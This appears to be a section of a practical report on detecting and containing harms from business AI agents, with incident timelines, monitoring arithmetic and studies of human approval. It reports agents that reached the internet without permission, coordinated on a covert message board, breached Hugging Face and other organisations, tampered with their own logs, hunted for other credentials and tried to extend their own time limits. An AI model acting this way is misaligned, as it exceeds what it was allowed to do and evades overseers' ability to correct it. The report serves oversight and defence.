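Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into it during tests of how well they could exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and meant to keep the agents away from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report it published the same day.

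| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees some of this |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff investigate and let the test continue |
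| 4–5 July | The server fails, another alert follows, and OpenAI takes the server offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
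| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI took nine days, from 11 to 20 July, to notice the harm to Hugging Face. The intrusion was over by 13 July, at least a week before OpenAI noticed, so even an immediate response would have been too late to stop it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, at most five days after it began.

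Most of the delay came after the monitoring tool raised an alert. The alert came one day after the agents had taken over the server and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The staff who investigated worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the on-call staff then decided the test didn't need to stop. Because they didn't recognise the activity as harm, this doesn't count as noticing in the sense used here. Another 22 days passed before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, whereas the online shop's estimate allowed 20 minutes for the same step.

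The decision on 27 June probably looked more reasonable then than it does now. The agents' assignment was to break into software, so an alert about suspicious network activity could easily be mistaken for a result of that work. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. A business can make the same mistake whenever an agent's normal work resembles the harm. At the online shop, a clerk might dismiss an alert about a burst of refunds in the week after Christmas.

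OpenAI also lost time because what one team knew didn't reach another. An internal team had seen some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July didn't know about the message board or its importance. They fixed the faults they knew about, which happened to clear the board, and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents were doing. The agents were back on the internet a day later.

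OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July and blocked them completely the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It is unclear whether the other versions could still have done damage, so OpenAI may have taken anywhere from one to ten days to stop the harm.

### Breaches found by searching old logs

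Anthropic discovered that some of its models had breached outside organisations' systems only when it reviewed records of past cybersecurity tests, following OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The review covered more than 140,000 runs, according to Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the tests involved to April.

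If the first breach was in April, Anthropic took roughly three to four months to notice it. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an article by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that Anthropic discovered the incidents through its own review, not from a victim's report, and notified the affected organisations within days of starting that review. Only one of the incidents involved a model that recognised by itself that it had reached a real system and stopped.

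The evidence had been in the records since the spring, but Anthropic looked for it only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. If OpenAI had disclosed that incident a month later, Anthropic might well have taken a month longer too. This suggests an easy habit for any company that keeps logs of its agents, which is to search them whenever someone else reports a new kind of failure in a similar agent.

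OpenAI's own search is far larger. It is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and spending more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. Three months at that rate would cost more than $45 million. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Neither NDTV nor TechSpot reports how many of them had noticed anything before OpenAI contacted them.

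One of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed since 23 September involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The AI Incident Database lists it as unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal during a research task. The agent was supposed to summarise public figures on medical spending, but when the site denied it access by one route, it tried another. The Indian Express doesn't give the date of the entry or of its discovery, so the time to detection can't be worked out from its account. It quotes Chetan Arora of Monash University, who thinks a monitoring system should have treated a second attempt after a refusal as a warning sign. If he is right, someone could have noticed on the day it happened.

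A search of old logs works only if the company still has them. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days and starts searching on 21 July can look back only as far as 22 April. It could permanently miss a breach that happened in the first three weeks of April.

The same kind of search can take a small firm very little time. The furniture maker could compare last year's payments to the varnish supplier with the deliveries it received. That might take an afternoon and would reveal every double payment so far.

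### What carries over from laboratories to businesses

The frequency of these attacks doesn't carry over to business agents. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents were working on hacking tasks, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during such tests and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT product. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but it would be surprising if those safeguards made no difference.

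The length of the delays doesn't carry over directly either. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and Arora argues that none of them looked suspicious individually. A furniture maker with two agents has much less to watch, but it has no security staff on call.

The reasons for the delays are more relevant to a business, because they have little to do with how advanced the model was. People mistook an alert for normal activity, or knew something and didn't pass it on. Records that would have revealed the problem went unread for months. A clerk and a bookkeeper could make the same mistakes with a simple refund agent. The owner of a business agent can therefore ask, for each delay in the estimate, whether any of these mistakes could happen there.

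### Why disclosure time is not detection time

The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. On 30 October 2026 it contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosure can come later than detection, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate of detection time.

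Seventy days would usually be too long an estimate of the time to notice, because it also includes the time between noticing and publishing. A company may notice a harm within an hour, then spend two months finding the cause, repairing the weakness and warning the people affected. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is far too long, but accepted that the right time depends partly on how long the repair takes.

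Disclosure time sets an upper limit on the time to notice, because someone must notice a harm before anyone can disclose it. In at least half of the ledger's incidents, therefore, someone noticed within 70 days, though it may have been the victim. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The result also depends on which event counts as the first action. For OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, the possible answers are far apart:

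| First action | Days until OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| First break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 10 |
| Takeover of OpenAI's server, 26 June | 25 |
| First note on the message board, 12 May | 70 |

The last figure happens to equal the median for Manifold's whole ledger. All three starting points are defensible, so a median of these numbers is only a rough guide even to how long disclosure took.

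### Whether routine monitoring would have caught them

METR's running list has 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both went beyond its task and used some deception. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

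This is encouraging, because a company wouldn't have needed unusual technology to find these cases. The Hugging Face attack supports this. OpenAI had not been using the automatic reviewer from its commercial products in those tests, but it later ran the reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because of how METR collected the cases. An incident gets onto the list only if someone caught it, so an agent that successfully erased its traces would be missing. The list also leaves out honest mistakes. A monitor that looks for agents defying their instructions would not flag the double payments for varnish, because the agent made them by mistake while doing its job. A monitor that reads the log after each task would have caught the PocketOS deletion too late.

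Newer agents may also be harder to catch. Arora told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to tamper with their own activity logs. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as critical security systems. Later that month it reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR's conclusion about routine monitoring is therefore safest to apply to agents that cannot change their own logs.

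### Which harms people notice quickly

People notice a deletion quickly when they need what is missing. Yue and PocketOS's founder saw the deletions happen, and Baude found out after lunch. A deletion can go unnoticed if nobody uses the files. If an agent deleted the furniture maker's drawings of a chair the firm stopped making years ago, the firm might find out only when a customer asked for a replacement part.

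Nothing goes missing when an agent copies a password or gets into another organisation's computer, so the company that runs the agent can carry on as before, as can the victim for a while. In the cases above, OpenAI took nine days to notice, the company in the password case took possibly three weeks or more, and Anthropic probably took three to four months. Meta's two hours would be an exception, but that account has too little detail to explain why Meta noticed sooner.

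Expertise doesn't seem to explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many security specialists, yet a law professor noticed sooner because his syllabus was gone. For an owner looking for a precedent, matching the kind of harm is therefore more important than matching the industry or company size. For the leaked door codes, the months Anthropic took to notice are a better guide than the seconds PocketOS took, even though PocketOS is closer in size to a furniture maker.

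### How reported cases distort the picture

Incident records, like the surveys, miss the slowest cases, so the recorded times are probably too short for quiet harms. Suppose ten incidents begin every month, and five become public after one month and the other five after ten months. After 16 months, the public record would contain 75 fast cases, from the first 15 months, but only 30 slow ones, from the first six. Slow cases would make up 29% of the record instead of half, and the average delay would appear to be about 3.6 months instead of 5.5. Incidents that nobody ever discovers would make the error larger.

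Manifold's ledger covers 16 months at most, so it can't include a breach from August 2026 that takes a year to discover. The 70-day median may therefore underestimate how long disclosure takes, and it may also overestimate detection time.

Which incidents get recorded also depends on how much each company publishes. On METR's list, 21 of the 44 incidents come from documents Anthropic published about its models, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors.

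Better records would make it easier to tell how long incidents went unnoticed. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the collection used above to judge plausibility, already records how each incident came to light, but it would be more useful if it also gave a date for each step.

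Until then, a recorded case can show an owner that a certain delay is possible, but not that a longer one is unlikely. If the customer service manager claims that the furniture maker would notice leaked door codes within a day, Anthropic's experience is a good reason to ask how. But it doesn't justify writing "four months" in the register, because the furniture maker has no plans to search its logs, and the leak could otherwise stay hidden for years.

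## Choosing monitoring and limits that fit the time

Once a company knows the detection window for a harm, it can rule out many controls. A daily check is too slow for a harm that someone has to notice within an hour, and overnight staffing is unnecessary for one that takes months to become serious. A control fits only if it would reveal the harm within the window even in the worst case. The bands below are approximate.

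| Detection window | Control | Records it needs | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less, or negative | Remove the access, block the action or require approval | Each request and the decision on it | The program that carries out the action, or an approver |
| Minutes | An automatic check that can stop the agent | Actions, almost as they happen | The check itself |
| Hours | Alerts | Actions, within minutes, with enough detail to judge them | Someone on duty |
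| Days | A daily comparison of results | Results, and an independent record to compare them with | Someone in the department concerned |
| Weeks or more | An audit | Everything since the last audit, or longer | Someone who doesn't run the agent |

OpenAI gives a minimum list of records that would serve every band, including who started the task, which agent acted, which tool and destination it used, who approved the action and what changed as a result. A company using agents should check that they produce these records before it chooses a monitor. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent software doesn't produce such records consistently.

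### When the window is seconds or less

If an agent doesn't need a permission, removing it is usually the safeguard that takes the least work. The furniture maker's complaints agent needs the record of the customer who wrote, but not those of the other 11,999 customers. A small program could look up the sender and give the agent only that record. Another could let the agent open the delivery company's tracking pages and no other website. Each might take a programmer a few days, and either would prevent the whole database from leaking through the web.

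If the agent does need the permission, the company can block its harmful uses. OpenAI recommends placing such a limit as close as possible to where the action takes effect, for example in the payment program. It distinguishes enforced limits from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews the agent's actions and recommends asking a person. An advisory check can be wrong, so it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen.

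Blocks usually fail because the agent can reach the same result another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. Whoever sets up a block should therefore list the other ways around it and try them with the agent's credential.

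Businesses need agents to take some kinds of action that no fixed rule can sort into right and wrong. A person has to approve each of these actions beforehand, which takes staff time and works less well than many companies assume.

### When the window is minutes

People rarely react within minutes, so the monitor needs to be able to suspend the agent itself. This can help more than checking more often. At worst, the online shop's hourly monitor raises an alert after 90 minutes, and the staff then take another 100 minutes to stop the agent. If the monitor could suspend the agent within a minute of the alert, the agent would run for at most 91 minutes and lose $3,640. The shop can bear a loss of $5,000, so it wouldn't need more frequent checks.

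The main drawback is that the check can stop the agent when nothing is wrong. If a busy sale triggers it, genuine customers wait until a clerk restarts the agent. Anthropic reduced this problem in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's check blocks only the one action and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the program if no person is there.

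OpenAI advises companies to automate only containment steps that they have approved in advance and whose effects are clearly limited. Suspending the refund agent would qualify, but cancelling all of the day's refunds probably wouldn't, since most of them are genuine.

An automatic check often fails because the harm stays below its threshold. At the shop, 15 wrong refunds an hour ($900) would not trigger the check. A second rule could suspend the agent when the day's refunds exceed the usual amount by $2,500. This rule would stop the agent within about four hours and limit the loss to about $3,500.

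The check can also crash, and a crashed check raises no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong. The payment program should therefore refuse refunds if the check hasn't run for, say, 70 minutes.

### When the window is hours

If the company has a few hours to act, it can send alerts to a person, as long as someone is on duty whenever the agent works. A week has 168 hours, so round-the-clock staffing takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small shop can avoid round-the-clock staffing by letting the agent prepare refunds at night but pay them only after 8 a.m.

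Alerts fail when nobody opens them or when somebody mistakes the harm for normal work, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. The first problem is easier to fix, because any alert left unopened for 15 minutes can go to a second person. To help with the second, the alert can include the harm sentence from the register ("the agent may be paying refunds for parcels that arrived") and a few of the cases, so that the clerk has something specific to check.

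### When the window is days

The furniture maker has four days to notice redirected timber payments. Someone in finance can check each day's changes to bank details against the original contracts. At 15 minutes a day, this takes about 60 hours a year.

The comparison often fails because people use the supplier list, which the agent can change, instead of the contracts. It also tends to lapse when the person who does it is on holiday. The simplest remedy is to let the agent make payments only on days when somebody does the comparison.

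### When the window is weeks or more

Regular audits are enough to catch the double payments to the varnish supplier, which take 50 weeks to reach the tolerable loss. If the firm needs a week to respond, the window for noticing them is 49 weeks. An audit might take two weeks and could miss the problem the first time. To allow for one missed detection, two audit intervals plus the two weeks for the second audit have to fit into the window, so the firm should audit at least every 23 weeks. It also has to keep its payment and delivery records for about a year.

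Audits often fail because the auditor checks only whether the work looks complete. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory where agents appeared to complete scientific tasks, but closer review revealed shortcuts or misaligned data. The furniture maker's auditor should therefore check for the harm itself, by matching payments to deliveries, instead of reading the agent's summaries.

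### Making the window longer

A company can also slow the harm down or make it reversible, so that its existing checks are fast enough.

#### Caps

The formula for the detection window also gives the highest safe cap:

cap = tolerable loss ÷ (detection time + response time)

The shop's drill suggested that its staff could take 196 minutes to notice the wrong refunds and 50 to stop them, a total of 4.1 hours. To limit the loss to $5,000 over that time, the shop would have to cap refunds at about $1,220 an hour. If genuine refunds have never exceeded $900 an hour, this cap should block few, if any, of them, and the shop can keep its slow response process during working hours. Over a weekend, when an alert can wait another 62 hours, the cap would have to be about $75 an hour. That is little more than one refund, so the shop might as well hold all refunds until Monday.

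The cap should apply to all copies of the agent together, because five copies, each capped at $1,220 an hour, could lose $6,100 an hour. The agent also must not be able to change the cap. Passi and Singh recount that when Sakana AI set time limits for its research agent, the agent tried to edit the code to extend them.

A cap can make a harm harder to notice. If the shop normally refunds $400 an hour, a cap of $1,220 limits the excess to $820, and an alert set at $1,000 above normal will never go off. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger its own alert.

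Capping how often an agent can repeat an action is also worthwhile. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then compound it with further actions. For example, the agent could have to wait for a person after two failed attempts to repair something.

#### Delays before sending or paying

A delay helps only if somebody could discover the harm before the delay ends. The furniture maker could wait two days before using a supplier's new bank details and automatically notify the supplier at the address in the original contract. The timber merchant could then object before any money moves, instead of complaining after three weeks. Each genuine change would delay one payment by two days.

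#### Reversible deletion and separate backups

Deleted files can go to a bin that keeps them for 30 days and that the agent has no permission to empty. The company pays for some extra storage and has to make sure it eventually erases personal data it is no longer allowed to keep.

Backups should be in a separate account that the agent's credential can't access. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose a day's work. The company also has to keep backups for longer than it might take to notice the damage. If an agent garbles the supplier records and nobody notices for 21 days, a company that keeps only 14 days of backups will have no clean copy. Keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this cheaply.

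#### When this is cheaper than faster monitoring

Slowing an agent down usually costs less than paying someone to watch it if the agent's normal work can wait and rarely comes near the limit. The online shop has no staff for 118 hours a week. Covering those hours with one person at $30 an hour would cost about $184,000 a year, while holding night-time refunds until morning makes some customers wait a few hours.

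Faster monitoring makes more sense when an agent's legitimate work is large and urgent. An agent that pays all salaries on the last day of the month would hit almost any useful cap, so it needs a check that compares each salary with the contract before payment. Caps and backups can't undo a data leak, though a cap can limit how many people it affects.

### Deciding which agents to examine first

A company with 40 agents may not be able to calculate all its windows at once. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a quicker way to sort the agents. The factors are the stakes, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do.

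| Factor | More need for real-time detection | Less need |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Sensitive data, legal liability, people's health or safety, critical code | Scheduling, summaries, website text |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Test environments, outside services that sometimes allow an undo |
| Affordances | Chooses and combines tools itself, remembers earlier sessions | Predefined tools and workflows |

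Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so a company probably can't afford it for every agent.

This works well for a first sort, but it doesn't determine how quickly each harm must be detected. The furniture maker's invoice agent would get one rating, although its two harms have windows of four days and 49 weeks. Outside services that sometimes allow an undo are also a risk, because the undo may not cover the requests an agent sends, as happened to PocketOS.

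### How many false alarms a monitor produces

A monitor that checks everything can produce more alerts than anyone can read. Suppose a company's agents carry out 20,000 actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, producing about 100 false alerts a day. If one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, the agents take an average of 0.2 such actions a day, and a monitor that catches 80% of them raises 0.16 real alerts a day. About one alert in 626 is then real (100.16 ÷ 0.16).

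At five minutes each, the alerts take 8.3 staff hours a day. A clerk who works eight hours falls 20 minutes further behind every day and is seven hours behind after 21 working days. By then, alerts that need a response within a few hours are read too late. Because 625 of every 626 alerts are false alarms, the clerk will probably start closing them unread.

The company could instead monitor only for the harm listed in its register. Suppose only 200 of the daily actions, such as changes to bank details, could cause that harm, and that these include half of the seriously harmful actions. The same error rates would then give a very different result.

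| | All actions | Listed harm only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked a day | 20,000 | 200 |
| False alerts a day | 100 | 1 |
| Real alerts | One in about 6 days | One in about 12 days |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 626 | About 1 in 14 |
| Staff time a day | 8.3 hours | About 5 minutes |

The narrow monitor catches half as many harmful actions because it doesn't check for the others. But a clerk who gets one alert a day has time to phone the supplier about it, so the company may well stop more harm than before. The company can add another narrow monitor for the agent's other entry in the register, and use caps and audits for the remaining actions.

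Another way to reduce false alarms is to check each flagged action again more carefully. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its own employees' use of Claude Code. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and a slower review of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. At 20,000 actions a day, that would be 80 false alerts instead of 1,700. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true share could be from about 8% to 30%.

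### What monitoring tends to miss

Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour. The examples and remedies in the table apply his list to the two fictional firms.

| Behaviour | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic | 15 wrong refunds an hour | Totals over days and weeks |
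| Coordination that is visible only across several agents | One agent orders from a fake supplier and another pays the invoice | A check on first payments to new suppliers, whichever agent makes them |
| An agent editing its own activity log | The invoice agent removes a change of bank details from its log | The payment program's own records |
| Using a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended | The complaints agent puts customers' details into a web address | A check on what leaves the company and where it goes |

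Arora also points out that an agent's powers can grow gradually as it gains access to more tools, without anyone reconsidering whether those powers still suit its task. No single step looks like an incident, and a monitor can't catch the growth unless somebody has written down what the agent is allowed to do. The list of each agent's tools and credentials can serve as that record if the owner compares it with the agent's actual permissions every month or so.

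An agent can also change without gaining new permissions. Suppose the complaints agent remembers earlier conversations, and a stranger persuades it to remember that replies should always include delivery notes. It now behaves differently from the agent the company tested. The companion report to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses this problem as runtime assurance, which means making sure that a working agent still has the properties it had when the company approved it. The report recommends checking information before the agent stores it in long-term memory and saving earlier versions of the memory so that someone can restore them. Monitoring for such changes must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports.

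Even an independent monitor that reviews each action before the agent carries it out has weaknesses. METR found several in a basic version, according to The Indian Express. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade it. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear the action. The company can test for all four failures in its drills.

### Stopping a task and revoking its access

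Ending an agent's task and revoking its access are separate steps, and a company that takes only one of them may keep losing money.

If the online shop ends the agent's task without cancelling its access token, the payment program may keep accepting the token for another hour. In that time, another copy of the agent, an automatically restarted agent or a thief who has copied the token could use it to pay 40 more wrong refunds, totaling $2,400.

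If the shop only revokes the token, the payment program may still pay refunds it has already accepted. With 50 refunds in the queue, that would cost $3,000. The agent also keeps running and may look for another way to get access. Anthropic describes an agent that got a login error and, instead of asking for permission, began searching settings files for other credentials.

The shop should therefore suspend the task and revoke its access at about the same time, then cancel whatever is in the queue. OpenAI notes that a credential service can stop issuing new tokens, but those already issued work until they expire or someone revokes them. If the payment program can't revoke a token early, the token's lifetime sets a minimum for the response time. Tokens that expire after five minutes would solve most of the problem.

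The Singapore AI Safety Institute report goes further with a principle it calls interruptibility. People must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with those controls. The off switch therefore has to run on a separate system. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for both stopping the agent and reversing its effects. For the shop, that means recording which task each refund came from, so that a clerk can find all the wrong refunds together.

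The report also describes responses between doing nothing and switching the agent off. One scheme, from IBM, starts by slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and uses a permanent off switch only in critical cases. Having milder options could also help people act sooner. A clerk who is unsure about an alert may hesitate to stop all refunds, but will more readily reduce the limit to $100 an hour while investigating. The report leaves companies to decide when to use each response. The detection window can help them decide, because a company with ten minutes left has no time to try the milder responses first.

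### How reliable human approval is

Requiring approval can stop a harm before it starts, which no alert can do. But people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Three studies from 2026 measured how often people stopped an action they should have refused.

| Study | Who decided | What they saw | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | An ordinary approval prompt | 45% |
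| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | The combined effect of the agent's steps | 76% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | A plain description of each action | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | An ordinary approval prompt | 14% |

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt shows nothing wrong. A better prompt showed that the file came from the full invoices, but it also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. With a plain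 chronological log of the same facts, people stopped 68% of the bad requests, so much of the benefit probably came from having the facts at all.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond its task, though some of these were minor, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Another group, which could set rules in advance, did worse, stopping only 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A company that relies on "ask first" to prevent its agent's worst plausible harm may be making the same mistake. For any action the agent doesn't need to take, the rule should be "never".

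The third study is the most worrying. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more out of 1,053. Anthropic used the result to justify making the automatic check its default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

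Still, the low figure may be closest to what a business should expect. Half of the requests in Hossain's study and more than a third in Yan's were bad, so people had reason to stay alert. In a company where one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, an approver might never see one. Passi and Singh similarly argue that agents that work correctly most of the time may be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

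Records of actual damage also suggest that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

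The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a program that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest. Companies can also let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its actions can't affect anything else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

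People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject a plan because it is unsuitable rather than dangerous, but they appear to read it.

The staff time needed for approvals also depends on how often the agent asks. At 33 seconds each, approving 20,000 actions a day would take more than 180 staff hours. The furniture maker's suppliers might change their bank details three times a month, and a ten-minute phone call to check each change would take half an hour in total. A call is also better than an approval button because it gives the approver information that didn't come from the agent.

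The approver needs enough time and the authority to say no. Without these, the approver mainly serves as someone to blame. The approval prompt should show whether the action is reversible, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. Attackers may also try to tire the approver out, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute report mentions. A fraudster could send dozens of harmless requests before the forged one, so an unusual number of requests is a reason to slow down.

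A company can test its approvers by occasionally adding a request that they should refuse, with a safeguard that stops it from taking effect. If they approve many of these, the company shouldn't count approval as protection against the worst plausible harm, and should block the action or remove the agent's access.

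## Rules that fix a time for noticing or reporting

The detection window in the earlier examples depends on how much loss a company has decided it can bear. Many laws also limit how long an organisation may take to report a problem it already knows about, but very few set a time limit for noticing one.

### Five seconds to raise an alert

Investment firms that trade by algorithm are subject to one of the few rules that limit how long noticing a problem can take. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to monitor for disorderly trading in real time whenever they are sending orders, and their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. A related EU regulation sets the same limit for trading venues, on the grounds that an alert must be as close to instant as technically possible to be effective.

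Even this rule doesn't limit the whole detection time, because someone still has to read and understand the alert, and the regulation sets no time limit for that. It does require both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to do the monitoring. The firm must also test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

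Alerts for market manipulation must be ready at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of it if part of the process is manual. Firms look for manipulation mainly to report suspicious trades to the authorities, and those reports can wait a day. Disorderly trading needs faster alerts because it can ruin a firm within minutes.

The European Commission also requires a stop function called "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue, and to identify which algorithm sent each one. It must have a policy for using this function and test its emergency arrangements every year. A separate control switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated member of staff may switch it on again.

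An AI agent that traded for such a firm would presumably have to meet the same requirements.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The failure of the US broker Knight Capital shows why an alert alone may not be enough. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

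In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August a setting intended for the new software activated the old function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

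Knight's first warning came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system sent the first of 97 emails to a group of employees. The emails identified the router and the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account at the opening, so the firm probably spent much of the 45 minutes responding to the problem. Their monitoring program raised no alerts, didn't display the limits and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function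 there as well.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when a position exceeded it. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, so even a five-second alert would have come too late. An alert could still have reduced the loss. If the loss grew steadily, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

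### How long a company has to report

Most reporting laws count their deadlines from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. The table gives the main European deadlines. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, NIS2 is its cybersecurity directive for important sectors, and DORA is its law on the digital resilience of financial firms. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work.

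| Law | Who has to report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that notification |
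| DORA and its reporting rules | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major, or becoming aware of it | First notification within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness; an update 72 hours after that; a final report a month after the update |
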